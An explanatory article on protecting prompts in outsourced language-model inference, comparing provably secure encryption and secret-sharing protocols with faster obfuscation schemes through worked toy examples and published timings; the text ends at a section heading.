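# Heuristic and provable security for outsourced machine learning

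## Running a model on a machine you do not trust

Outsourced inference means running a trained machine-learning model on hardware that belongs to someone other than the owner of the input. The practice is common because large language models need more memory and processing power than most organisations have, but it lets whoever controls the hardware see the input. Researchers have developed two broad kinds of protection. The first uses protocols with a mathematical proof of secrecy, which tend to be slow. The second disguises the input and runs at close to normal speed, but the only evidence for its security is that it has withstood the attacks tried so far.

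Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient notes but has no suitable graphics processors (GPUs). It rents a cluster and installs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The hospital is the client, which owns the private input and wants the model's output. The company that runs the cluster is the host. An ordinary encrypted connection protects each note on its way to the cluster, but the host's machines must decrypt the note before the model can process it, and its privacy then depends entirely on the host's good conduct.

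### One prompt through the model

Software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an ID number. An embedding table then supplies a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each ID. The smaller version of Meta's open-weight Llama-3 has a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, according to *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025). Without protection, the host sees the IDs and can turn them back into text. The hospital could do these two steps itself, since they take little computation, and send only the vectors. That alone does not protect the note, because the embedding table is public and the host can look up which row each vector came from.

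The vectors then pass through the layers, all of which have the same structure. In the attention part of a layer, the host multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and gives token j the weight

exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₜ exp(q·kₜ/√d),

where d is the length of the query vector. This function is the softmax. The host adds up the values in these proportions and multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix. A feed-forward part follows, with more matrix products and a curved function, SiLU, between them. Before each part a normalisation step rescales the vectors. What a layer passes on for each token is that token's hidden state.

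It is not safe to reveal a hidden state from the middle of the model, because the prompt can be recovered from it. Engineers long treated these states, which look like 4,096 meaningless numbers, as hard to reverse. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts lead to different hidden states and gave an algorithm that recovers the exact text. Dong and colleagues rebuilt a 4,112-token medical consultation almost completely from its hidden states in a middle layer of Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100.

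The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The host stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text and remains after each computation, which makes it a convenient target. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always leave it unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the service too much. The paper also shows how a host with the cache and the weights can reconstruct the prompt. In older models the key matrix is square, and the host can invert it to recover the embeddings from the first layer's keys. Llama-3's key matrix is not square, so the host instead runs candidate tokens through its own copy of the model and keeps the one whose keys best match those in the cache.

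After the last layer, one more matrix product yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the host uses those scores to pick the next token. That token becomes the input to the next round. The host therefore sees each token of the response as it is generated, and a scheme that hid the note but not the output would still let the host read a summary of the note.

### Cheap steps and awkward steps

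Nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix products. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) reports that for GPT-2, an older and smaller model, with 8,192 tokens of text, matrix products make up 99.43% of all operations and the softmax 0.56%. The softmax takes a larger share of run time, 22% on an Nvidia H100, which can do 256 times as many multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle as exponentials. Still, matrix products are most of the work a client without GPUs needs to outsource.

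They are also the easiest part to hide. Suppose the client adds a vector of random numbers r, a mask, to its vector x before sending it. The host multiplies by the weight matrix W and returns

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.

The client subtracts Wr to recover Wx, but computing Wr afresh takes as much work as the job it is outsourcing. For a nonlinear function such as SiLU, no comparable rule recovers f(x) from f(x + r), so the client would have to remove the mask and apply the function itself.

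Encryption runs into the same trouble in another form. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, use homomorphic encryption, which lets the host compute on ciphertexts without decrypting them. Their scheme, CKKS, can add and multiply encrypted numbers but cannot directly take an exponential, a quotient or an inverse square root, so they replace the nonlinear functions with polynomials or iterative circuits. How complicated a polynomial must be depends on the range of inputs it has to cover. For an interval of half-width h and a permitted error τ, a polynomial of degree

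h · (C/τ)^(1/s)

is sufficient, where C and s depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, twice the range calls for twice the degree. Language models make this worse, since a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest and stretch the range for all of them. Higher degrees need more multiplications in succession, and a ciphertext tolerates only a limited number before it needs a slow refresh.

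Cryptography reverses which steps of a model are the most demanding, as Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) observe in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a survey of 62 cryptographic systems. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that the nonlinear steps take 970.58 of the 985.66 seconds needed to run one encrypted layer of GPT-2. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly and none sees the others' inputs, has a similar bottleneck. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) cites earlier measurements on the small model BERT in which softmax and another nonlinear function, GeLU, took 67.8% and 18.6% of the time. The shares depend heavily on the system, and the GPT-2 estimate comes from a design that uses extra computation to make the nonlinear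 steps more precise. But these steps take most of the time in both cases, which explains why so many schemes treat linear and nonlinear steps differently.

### What there is to protect

The hospital's main concern is protecting the prompt, closely followed by the response. The weights may also need protection, from either the host or the customer, depending on who owns them. An unmodified open-weight model has no secret weights, but if the hospital has trained the model further on its own records, it will want to keep the new weights from the host. In a commercial service, the provider usually owns the model and does not want customers to copy it. *SpliTEE* (2026) has the competing goals of hiding the weights from the user and the prompt from the provider. According to Das and colleagues, protecting both sides at once has the highest overhead of the options.

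The hospital also needs the result to be correct. A host could save money by answering with a smaller model, and the hospital would have trouble noticing from individual summaries. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct service as one whose output distribution, for every input, lies within a small agreed distance of the contracted model's. The definition allows this distance because different chips and batch sizes produce harmless numerical differences. The paper cites an audit from mid-2024 in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave output distributions that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

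Secrecy and correctness are separate properties. A host can compute the wrong summary without learning anything about the note, and it can prove that it ran the right model even if it has read everything.

Even a well-encrypted system usually leaks some information. Das and colleagues list text length, token count, batch size and communication volume, and found that some papers model this leakage formally while others exclude it or don't mention it. The length of a discharge note is probably harmless, but revealing that a psychiatric ward sent forty of them in one night may not be.

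### The threat model

A claim of security means little until its author has said what the attacker can see and do. That statement is the threat model.

A threat model must first specify how the host behaves. An honest-but-curious host runs the computation correctly but tries to learn the private data from what it sees. Most of the systems in the survey by Das and colleagues assume this kind of host. A malicious host may also deviate from the protocol, and its wrong answers can threaten privacy as well as correctness. For example, it might corrupt one value, watch whether the client complains or retries, and infer something about the data from that reaction. Protecting against such behaviour adds substantial overhead.

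Public weights help the attacker a great deal, because the host can test any guess about the prompt on its own copy of the model. Keeping the weights private may only partly prevent this, because pretraining is so expensive that many private models are derived from public ones. Dong and colleagues first identify the public model from which a private one was derived, then use it to carry out the attack.

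A passive attacker only watches the client's traffic. A stronger attacker can also get inputs it chooses processed under the client's secret. If a hospital's system also summarises incoming e-mail, anyone, including an employee of the host, can supply such inputs by sending an e-mail.

A disguise that hides one note well may still fail after a thousand notes. If it swaps every token for a fixed substitute, the most frequent substitutes probably stand for the most frequent words. The attackers in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) include a host that collects these frequencies over time.

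Finally, some protocols split the data between two or more hosts so that each share alone looks random. They protect the data only as long as the hosts do not pool their shares. Relying on this condition makes the nonlinear steps faster, so two systems with the same reported speed may offer different security guarantees. Das and colleagues found 395 pairs of systems that shared a workload, but only one pair also matched in threat model, scope of protection, model accuracy and how resource use was counted.

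Fan and colleagues give a complete statement of their threat model. They assume an honest-but-curious server that knows the architecture, the weights, the length of the text and the run time, and that should learn nothing else about the prompt. They exclude malicious servers, denial of service, access patterns and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use.

### What a proof of security proves

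It is tempting to call a scheme secure if the host cannot recover the note. That is too weak. Goldreich, in *Foundations of Cryptography*, gives the example of a scheme that leaks the first part of a message while the whole remains out of reach. A host that learns only the diagnosis has learned the part that matters. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, asked instead that an attacker who knows the algorithm and sees the ciphertext learn nothing at all about the message. Cryptographers usually make this precise with a game:

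1. The client draws a secret key at random.
2. The attacker picks two inputs, x₀ and x₁, which must agree in whatever the scheme openly leaks, typically their length.
3. The client flips a fair coin and runs the protocol on x₀ or x₁ accordingly. The attacker receives everything the host would see.
4. The attacker guesses which input it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so an attacker's advantage is the distance between its probability of success and 1/2. A scheme is provably secure if someone has proved that this advantage is zero, or that it is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power, assuming that a problem believed to be hard really is hard. The advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large key lengths n.

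The game is demanding because the attacker chooses the inputs. The attacker may submit two notes that are identical except that one reports a positive test and the other a negative one. If it cannot tell which note the client used, the scheme does not leak the test result, even to someone who already knows the rest of the note. Goldreich proves that this condition is equivalent to semantic security, which means that anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the ciphertext, it could also compute from the message's length alone.

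In a stronger version, the attacker may also choose inputs and have the client disguise them under the same key. This breaks any scheme that always disguises the same input in the same way, because the attacker can request the disguised form of x₀ and compare it with the one it is trying to identify. A scheme that resists this attacker therefore needs something that changes with every message, normally fresh randomness.

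An unconditional guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The standard example is the one-time pad, which represents the data as whole numbers modulo q and adds a separate random number between 0 and q − 1 to each, again modulo q. Every possible result is then equally likely whatever the data was, so the attacker's advantage is exactly zero. The key must be as long as the data and can be used only once.

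Computational guarantees avoid that drawback. Goldreich writes that with them "impossibility is replaced by infeasibility". The proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack into a fast method for solving a mathematical problem assumed to be hard. For the encrypted Llama of Fan and colleagues, that problem is ring learning with errors, which involves noisy linear equations over polynomials, and nobody has proved that it is hard.

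A scheme has heuristic security when known attacks fail and its designers can give informal reasons for confidence, but no such proof exists. For example, Luo and colleagues propose a disguise for the KV cache and report that their own three attacks produced only noise against it. This is evidence that the disguise resists those three attacks, but it doesn't limit what a different attack could recover. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes several other schemes, which shuffle hidden states and whose designers base their security argument on the number of orderings a host would have to try.

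Computational proofs also rest on a heuristic, since the belief that the underlying problem is hard comes from failed attempts to solve it. But these failures are stronger evidence than failed attempts to break a custom disguise for a transformer. Many systems rely on the same few short mathematical problems, with a proof tying each system to one of them, so researchers have a strong reason to attack those problems. A custom disguise poses a new problem, which at first perhaps only its designers have studied.

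### The host knows the method

Both kinds of scheme have to remain secure even if an attacker knows the method, as long as the key stays secret. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set down this rule in 1883, in an article on military ciphers. The reasons are largely practical, since methods leak through software, staff and publications and are hard to replace, whereas a client can draw a new key instantly. Goldreich adds that publishing a scheme lets independent experts evaluate it.

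Under this rule, the hospital must assume that the host has read the paper describing the disguise, has the source code, and has downloaded the same model. The host can then apply the disguise to any note, under any key, and see the result. The hospital's only advantage is the random numbers it drew and kept secret.

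## The case for requiring a proof: encryption and secret sharing

A client cannot list every attack a host might try. A disguise that has withstood all published attacks may fail against one published next year, and a host that stored the traffic could then read old prompts. This matters to a hospital because patient notes stay sensitive for decades. A security proof covers every efficient attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumption holds.

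*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the confidentiality of homomorphic encryption as "mathematical", with no need to trust the host's hardware or software or to assume that several hosts will not collude. Zhou and colleagues, who compared 50 protections for commercial language-model services, rate cryptographic protocols as giving the strongest guarantees. Homomorphic encryption needs only one host but a great deal of computation. Secure multi-party computation needs less computation, but several parties must exchange large amounts of data.

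### Computing on ciphertexts with CKKS

Most work on fully encrypted language models uses CKKS, a scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. The client first packs a long list of numbers into a single polynomial. The positions in the list are called slots, and every operation acts on all of them at once. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama system in which a polynomial typically has 2¹⁶ coefficients and room for at least 32,768 numbers, enough for the vectors of eight Llama-3 tokens. Because the scheme works with whole numbers, the client multiplies its decimals by a large scaling factor Δ and rounds them.

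To encrypt a packed message m, the client draws a random a and a small random error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

b = −a·s + m + e (modulo Q)

and s is the secret key. Anyone who knows s can compute a·s + b, which equals m + e.

In CKKS these symbols stand for polynomials, but ordinary numbers show how it works. Let Q be 1,000,000, s be 7 and Δ be 100. To encrypt 3.2, the client scales it to 320, draws a = 654,321 and e = 2, and gets b = 420,075. Decryption gives 654,321 × 7 + 420,075 = 5,000,322, which is 322 modulo 1,000,000, or 3.22 after division by Δ. A host could find this toy key by trying small numbers. A real key has tens of thousands of coefficients, and the ring-learning-with-errors assumption is that nobody without the key can efficiently tell −a·s + e from random numbers. Under this assumption, −a·s + e hides m much as a one-time pad would, but the client stores only a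 short key. The error makes the key hard to find and also makes CKKS results approximate.

To add two encrypted numbers, the host adds their ciphertext pairs. Suppose the client encrypts 1.5 with a = 246,813 and e = −1, which gives b = 272,458. The sum of the two ciphertexts is (901,134, 692,533), which decrypts to 471, or 4.71. The exact sum is 4.70, but adding the ciphertexts also adds their errors.

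**Multiplication.** Multiplying a₁s + b₁ by a₂s + b₂ gives

b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The host can compute all three coefficients without knowing s. It then converts them back into a pair using an evaluation key, essentially an encryption of s² that the client supplied beforehand. In the example, this pair contains roughly 322 × 149 = 47,978, which stands for 4.80 because the scaling factor is now 100². To restore the original scale, the host divides everything by 100, which also reduces the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000 and leaves no room for another such product. Real ciphertexts start with a much larger modulus, but every multiplication in a chain still uses up part of it, called a level. Multiplying by a public weight also uses up a level, but it doesn't require the evaluation key.

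The host can rotate the whole list, shifting it in a circle, using further evaluation keys, but it cannot pick out a single slot. Rotation is enough for a matrix product. Take a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and an encrypted vector (5, 6). The host multiplies the vector slot by slot by the diagonal (1, 4), which gives (5, 24). It rotates the vector to (6, 5), multiplies by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product.

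Arranging a model's weights this way takes a lot of memory. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the encoded weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 would fill 112 terabytes, which they compress to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns. Evaluation keys typically add another 10 to 50 gigabytes.

Errors grow with each operation, and multiplications eventually exhaust the modulus. The host must then refresh the ciphertext without decrypting it, which is called **bootstrapping**. In the toy example, the host could treat the ciphertext's modulus of 10,000 as if it were 1,000,000 again. Decryption would then give 480 + 10,000k instead of 480, for some unknown whole number k. To remove the multiple of 10,000, the host evaluates, under encryption, a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by 10,000. Designers usually build this polynomial from a sine wave, which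 repeats at regular intervals as the remainder does.

This polynomial itself requires many multiplications. In Cerium, one bootstrap consumes 33 levels and leaves 18 for the model. Running Llama-3 on a 128-token prompt takes 5,890 bootstraps. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 19.5 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an H100, so all 5,890 would take about 115 of the prompt's 370 seconds.

### Softmax and SiLU as polynomials

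Fan and colleagues replace SiLU and the other non-polynomial functions with polynomials that minimize the largest error over a fixed interval. They first allow an error of 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, then test how far they can raise it for each kind of function before the model's predictions get worse.

Softmax needs an extra step, because exponentials vary too much for one polynomial of reasonable degree. The host first divides the scores by a power of two, which makes the exponential easy to approximate, and then doubles them back up. If the softmax weights for some scores are pᵢ, the weights for twice those scores are

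pᵢ² / Σⱼ pⱼ².

Squaring weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.36/0.52 and 0.16/0.52, or about 0.69 and 0.31. The host can do this using only squares, a sum and an approximate inverse square root, which it squares and multiplies by instead of dividing.

Park and colleagues shrink the model's unusually large values without retraining it, so the polynomials have smaller intervals to cover. They put a few fixed tokens in front of the prompt to absorb the extreme values that tend to occur at the start of a text. These tokens are public, so the host can process them unencrypted. Park and colleagues also rotate the vectors geometrically, which spreads a large value over several coordinates. For example, turning the vector (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7). Most of the rotations can be merged into the weights beforehand, and the model still computes the same function.

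### Splitting the data between servers

In secure multi-party computation, the client starts by splitting each private number into random shares that add up to it modulo some fixed number, and gives each server one share. The example below uses two servers, arithmetic modulo 100, and the private numbers x = 7 and y = 5.

| | Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
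| y | 5 | 91 | 14 |
| a | 13 | 50 | 63 |
| b | 8 | 77 | 31 |
| c = ab | 4 | 90 | 14 |

To add x and y, each server adds its own shares. Server A gets 53 and server B gets 59, which sum to 112, or 12 modulo 100. To multiply by a public weight, each server multiplies its own share by that weight. If the model's weights are public, the servers can therefore compute its matrix products without exchanging messages.

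Multiplying two private numbers is harder, because x·y depends on products of A's shares with B's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all split into shares before the private data arrives. The servers proceed as follows:

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. They exchange the results and learn ε = x − a = −6 and δ = y − b = −3.
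2. Both use the identity xy = c + εb + δa + εδ, which *SecureRouter* (2026) gives as the standard method for secure multiplication.
3. Server A computes 90 − 6·77 − 3·50 + 18 = −504, which is 96 modulo 100. Server B computes 14 − 6·31 − 3·63 = −361, which is 39. Only one of them adds the term εδ = 18.

The shares 96 and 39 add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100, which is 7 × 5. Neither server can learn anything about x and y from ε and δ, because a and b are uniformly random and neither server knows them. If the shares and triples are truly random, this guarantee holds against either server alone, no matter how much computing power it has.

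The servers need a new triple for every multiplication. If they reuse a mask, the difference between two masked values equals the difference between the private values (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026, *FuseFSS*).

Softmax and activation functions involve comparisons, which take many rounds of messages when built from additions and multiplications. Function secret sharing reduces this communication by splitting a function instead of a number. Before the computation, a trusted dealer draws a random mask r and prepares one key for each of the two servers. The servers then reveal only the masked value x + r. Each server evaluates its key on that value to get a share of f(x). Neither key alone reveals r.

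Suppose the servers need to test whether x is less than 10, and r is 95. Then x is less than 10 exactly when the masked value is from 95 to 99 or from 0 to 4. For x = 7, the masked value is 7 + 95 = 102, or 2 modulo 100, which is in that range. The keys let the servers compute shares of this yes-or-no answer without learning where the range begins.

Designers used to write a separate protocol of this kind for each nonlinear function. Ma and colleagues built a compiler that instead represents each function as a set of intervals with a simple polynomial on each. One operation makes all the comparisons needed to find the input's interval, and another looks up the coefficients of that interval's polynomial.

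Some protocols, such as BumbleBee, need no dealer or second host. The client and the host are the only parties, and they use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the nonlinear steps. Some other protocols that combine these techniques reveal intermediate values in shuffled order to save time, which leaves that step without a proof.

### What it costs now

The table shows how long several recent systems take to process a 128-token prompt, about a hundred words of English, with Llama-3-8B on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Jayashankar and colleagues measured the unencrypted time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the fastest encrypted result.

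| | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 0.03 s | – |
| Fan and colleagues | 366.4 s | – |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 370 s | 62 s |
| You and colleagues | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |

On one GPU, the fastest encrypted system takes roughly 3,000 times as long as ordinary inference. On eight GPUs it takes about 800 times as long, but the total GPU time rises to nearly 7,000 times that of the unencrypted run. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (May 2026) surveyed 20 CKKS systems in *SoK*. They put the gap at about four orders of magnitude and called the method "operationally impractical for many human-facing applications".

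These times are falling quickly. In January 2026, Park and colleagues quoted 295 seconds on eight H100s for an earlier version of Cerium, almost five times its current figure.

These figures cover only reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes much longer, because the model has to run once for every new token. Earlier encrypted systems could not easily add entries to an encrypted KV cache, because they arranged data in ciphertexts using layouts designed for a fixed size. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, designed a layout that lets the host append new keys and values with almost no extra computation. Their system generates a token with Llama-3-8B in just under 100 seconds on a GPU. A 200-token summary would take about five and a half hours.

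Park and colleagues need 33 seconds per token for the similar Llama-2-7B on eight consumer RTX 4090 GPUs. They encrypt only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt and process the rest without encryption. Processing the whole prompt takes 85 seconds before generation begins. This could suit a hospital that places long public treatment guidelines before a short patient note, but it doesn't help if the whole prompt is confidential. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the systems they surveyed both encrypt the entire prompt and leave the model unmodified.

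Multi-party protocols have different time and communication requirements. PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, was the first to run a 7-billion-parameter model and took about five minutes per token. According to Das and colleagues, BumbleBee needs 832 seconds and 5.6 gigabytes of communication per token for a model of this size on ordinary processors. SIGMA, which uses function secret sharing on GPUs, takes 23 to 38 seconds per pass for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

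But SIGMA's time leaves out the preparation, in which the dealer must supply 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys for each query. Over the 9.4-gigabit-per-second connection that Das and colleagues consider, even the smaller set would take more than three and a half minutes to arrive. Ma and colleagues made the whole process 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA on BERT and GPT-style models, and cut the size of the keys by 20 to 24%. If that reduction carried over to a 7-billion-parameter model, each query would still need nearly 200 gigabytes of keys.

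Defenders of encrypted inference reply that many tasks don't need a fast answer. Jayashankar and colleagues give the examples of a hospital estimating disease risk from genetic data, a law firm searching a client's documents over several weeks, and a company checking its private source code for vulnerabilities. This argument is convincing when the answer is a score or a label, which needs only one pass through the model, but it is much weaker for long written answers.

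### Comparing published timings

Of the 1,891 pairs of systems in the survey by Das and colleagues, 1,422 differed in their assumptions about the attacker or the parties involved, and 999 differed in how far they changed the model. The only directly comparable pair is NEXUS and the system that Gao, Fu and colleagues built to improve on it (*Euston*, 2026). Gao and colleagues report that their system is 8.8 times faster, but the two papers differ on whether to count the client's preparation in the total time.

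When a system processes inputs in batches, the average time per input can be much shorter than the wait for an answer. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 7.04 seconds per input for BERT-base, a small language model, on an RTX 5090, but this is an average over a batch of 256 inputs that takes about half an hour in total. You et al. report 17.8 seconds for a single input on the same GPU, so their system would be the better choice for someone with one urgent query.

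Das and colleagues also tried to identify the source of each reported speed-up. Better cryptographic protocols contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but they were never the only change. TurboFHE, which appeared after the survey, is a good example. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's encrypted version of Llama on one H100, a layer took 10.61 seconds with TurboFHE's software and 10.57 with Cerium's. Most of the difference between 370 and 94.5 seconds must therefore come from TurboFHE's encrypted algorithm, which was taken from a later version of Park and colleagues' work. TurboFHE's compiler does help when the work is spread over eight GPUs, where it speeds up Cerium's algorithm by a factor of 6.23, compared with 5.64 for Cerium's own software.

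In 2024, SIGMA protected a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest in the survey with conventional protection for the whole computation. Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the protocol. These projections extend each system's published results to larger models and don't account for later improvements, so they are better evidence of the rough scale of the problem than of any particular system's speed.

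### Who can install it

Even a fast protocol doesn't help a customer who cannot get the provider to run it. In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues found that customers could deploy 20 of the 50 protections on their own, but none of the ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms aimed at the provider. To hide a prompt from the provider, customers acting alone had only five methods of replacing or withholding sensitive text, which offer much weaker guarantees.

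This finding concerns commercial services where the provider controls both the model and the software. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented machines can install the encrypted version itself, since the host needs only the public weights, the ciphertexts and the evaluation keys. If a protocol requires two servers, the hospital can rent them from two different companies. Users of a closed model can do neither, because the provider will not give them the weights.

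### What the proofs leave out

Secret sharing keeps data private only if the servers never pool their shares. In function secret sharing, the dealer is also a risk, because it knows every mask and could reveal the private values by passing the masks to either server. The client could be its own dealer, but it would then have to generate and send hundreds of gigabytes of keys per query. To make collusion between servers less likely, a client can choose servers with different owners in different countries, though it cannot verify that they never share data. Supporters of homomorphic encryption consider it a decisive advantage that their approach needs only one host and keeps the secret key with the client.

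Only four of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues surveyed protect against malicious parties. Jayashankar and colleagues state that homomorphic encryption alone does not show that the host returned the right result.

A common cryptographic defense against malicious parties attaches a tag to every shared value x, equal to α·x for a secret random number α that the servers also hold only in shares. The servers update the tags along with the values. To avoid detection, a server that changes x by d must also change the tag by α·d, but it does not know α. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime q, the server has a 1 in q chance of guessing the correct change, and a wrong guess fails the final check. Ma and colleagues point to SHARK, which provides security against malicious servers for function secret sharing, and the survey by Das and colleagues includes Mosformer, a maliciously secure protocol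 for large transformers. The checks add time and communication, and they do not stop servers from pooling their shares.

CKKS computes approximately, and its security proof does not guarantee that the model's answer is accurate. You et al. measured a small relative error, 0.00035, in Llama's final hidden states. Al Badawi et al. found that models up to the size of Llama-3-8B keep high accuracy on standard tasks when polynomials replace their nonlinear functions.

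Unusual inputs are a greater concern, because a polynomial can be very inaccurate outside the interval it was designed for. Fan and colleagues compared internal values on two general collections of English text and found similar ranges overall, though some layers differed. They add safety margins and checks, but accept that calibration cannot guarantee that every input will stay within range. Patient notes full of abbreviations and laboratory values may well differ more from general English than the two collections differ from each other, so the hospital would need to test the encrypted model on its own notes.

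Encryption does not hide the length of the prompt or the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on commercial assistants that sent each token in a separate encrypted packet. Researchers used the packet sizes to reconstruct 29% of the responses and infer the topic of 55%. That attack would not work on CKKS ciphertexts, whose size does not depend on which token they contain. The number of tokens would still be visible unless the client padded every prompt and answer to a standard length, and the host would then have to do the same heavy computation on the padding as on real text.

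**Decrypted results.** The client must also be careful with what it reveals after decryption. In the toy example above, the host knows a = 654,321 and b = 420,075. If it also learns that the exact decrypted value is 322, it can solve

654,321·s + 420,075 = 322 (modulo 1,000,000)

and find the key, s = 7. Real CKKS ciphertexts have the same weakness if the client reveals their decrypted contents at full precision, and the usual proof does not cover a host that sees them. A hospital that keeps its summaries to itself is safe from this attack. One that sends numerical risk scores back to the company running the model should round them and add fresh random noise first.

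## The case for obfuscation: disguised data at ordinary speed

Encrypted language models of useful size need tens of seconds to generate each token, while customers of a commercial service expect dozens of tokens per second. Some engineers have therefore given up provable security for obfuscation, which disguises the data and weights but lets the host compute on them like ordinary numbers. They argue that most customers would otherwise send their prompts with no protection.

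### What a cloud company will install

Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and researchers at Nanjing University make the fullest version of this argument. Their March 2026 paper, *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, describes a system called AloePri and lists three conditions that any protection must meet before a cloud company will adopt it.

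**Speed and accuracy.** Customers must not notice the protection. The AloePri team cites 1968 research which found that people can perceive delays of more than 100 milliseconds. For accuracy, the team compares Claude 3, which scored 85.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 88.3%. If users can notice that 2.6-point difference, a provider that gives up as much accuracy for privacy will lose customers to one that doesn't. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), who built an earlier scheme called ObfusLM at the same two institutions, found that the methods then available lost too much accuracy for real use and mostly handled only classification.

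Large clusters mix GPUs with other accelerators, and many of these chips are too old to have a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates and encrypts memory. A protection that works only on new chips would leave the rest of the cluster unprotected or idle. This problem will matter less as operators replace their machines, but they have a strong financial reason to keep old ones running.

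A disguise that changes only the numbers in the weight files lets hosts keep using programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which took a great deal of engineering to build. These programs manage the KV cache, for example, and can process prompts on one group of machines while generating answers on another. Using a protocol that changes the computation means rebuilding all of this.

The argument also depends on the attacker having limited resources. AloePri is meant to provide "adjustable security for constrained attackers in real-world scenarios", not to stop the worst possible attacker. A cloud company has contracts and a reputation to protect, so the most likely threat may be an employee who browses the logs, and a modest obstacle could be enough to stop that person. But a client can't easily verify that an attacker's resources are limited, and once someone has published an attack, others can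 run it with little effort.

If all of this is correct, a partial barrier is better than plaintext for a customer who would have sent plaintext anyway. But a hospital that would otherwise have kept its notes on its own machines could trust a weak disguise and expose data that was previously safe.

### Why the model still works

Consider a network with one layer, whose input is x = (2, 1) and whose weight matrix W has the rows (1, −3) and (2, 4). Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To compute xW, the host multiplies each row of W by the matching coordinate of x and adds the results:

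2·(1, −3) + 1·(2, 4) = (4, −2).

ReLU turns this into (4, 0).

To disguise the computation, the client first swaps the two rows of W and then its two columns, so that the host holds a matrix with the rows (4, 2) and (−3, 1). The client also swaps the coordinates of x and sends (1, 2). The host computes

1·(4, 2) + 2·(−3, 1) = (−2, 4),

applies ReLU and returns (0, 4). The client swaps the coordinates back and gets the correct answer, (4, 0).

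Swapping the rows of W makes them match the swapped input, and swapping the columns changes only the order of the output. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the order doesn't affect the values it produces. The host does the same amount of work as before, and the result is exact.

The same method works for vectors of any length. A permutation matrix π contains only zeros and ones and reorders the coordinates of any vector it multiplies. Its transpose, πᵀ, restores the original order. If the client sends xπ and gives the host the weights πᵀWρ, where ρ is a second permutation, the host gets

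xπ · πᵀWρ = xWρ,

which is the correct product in the order given by ρ. The weights of the next layer begin with ρᵀ, which cancels ρ. The other parts of a language model also tolerate reordering. SiLU acts on each number separately, as ReLU does, and the normalisation step depends on the sum of the squares, which is the same in any order. In attention, the product q·k of a query and a key stays the same too. For q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 4) it is 3 + 8 = 11, and swapping the coordinates of both still gives 11.

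Between two nonlinear steps, the client can use much stronger disguises than a permutation. Let P have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let Q be its inverse, with the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Multiplying x by P turns (2, 1) into (2, 3), so the host no longer sees just a reordering of the original numbers. The disguised weights QW have the rows (−1, −7) and (2, 4), and the host still gets 2·(−1, −7) + 3·(2, 4) = (4, −2).

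However, this disguise does not work with ReLU. If the client applies P to the output as well, (4, −2) becomes (4, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Undoing P then gives (4, −2) instead of (4, 0). Designers can therefore disguise linear steps in many ways, but for most nonlinear steps they can do little beyond reordering.

### STIP, PermLLM and Centaur

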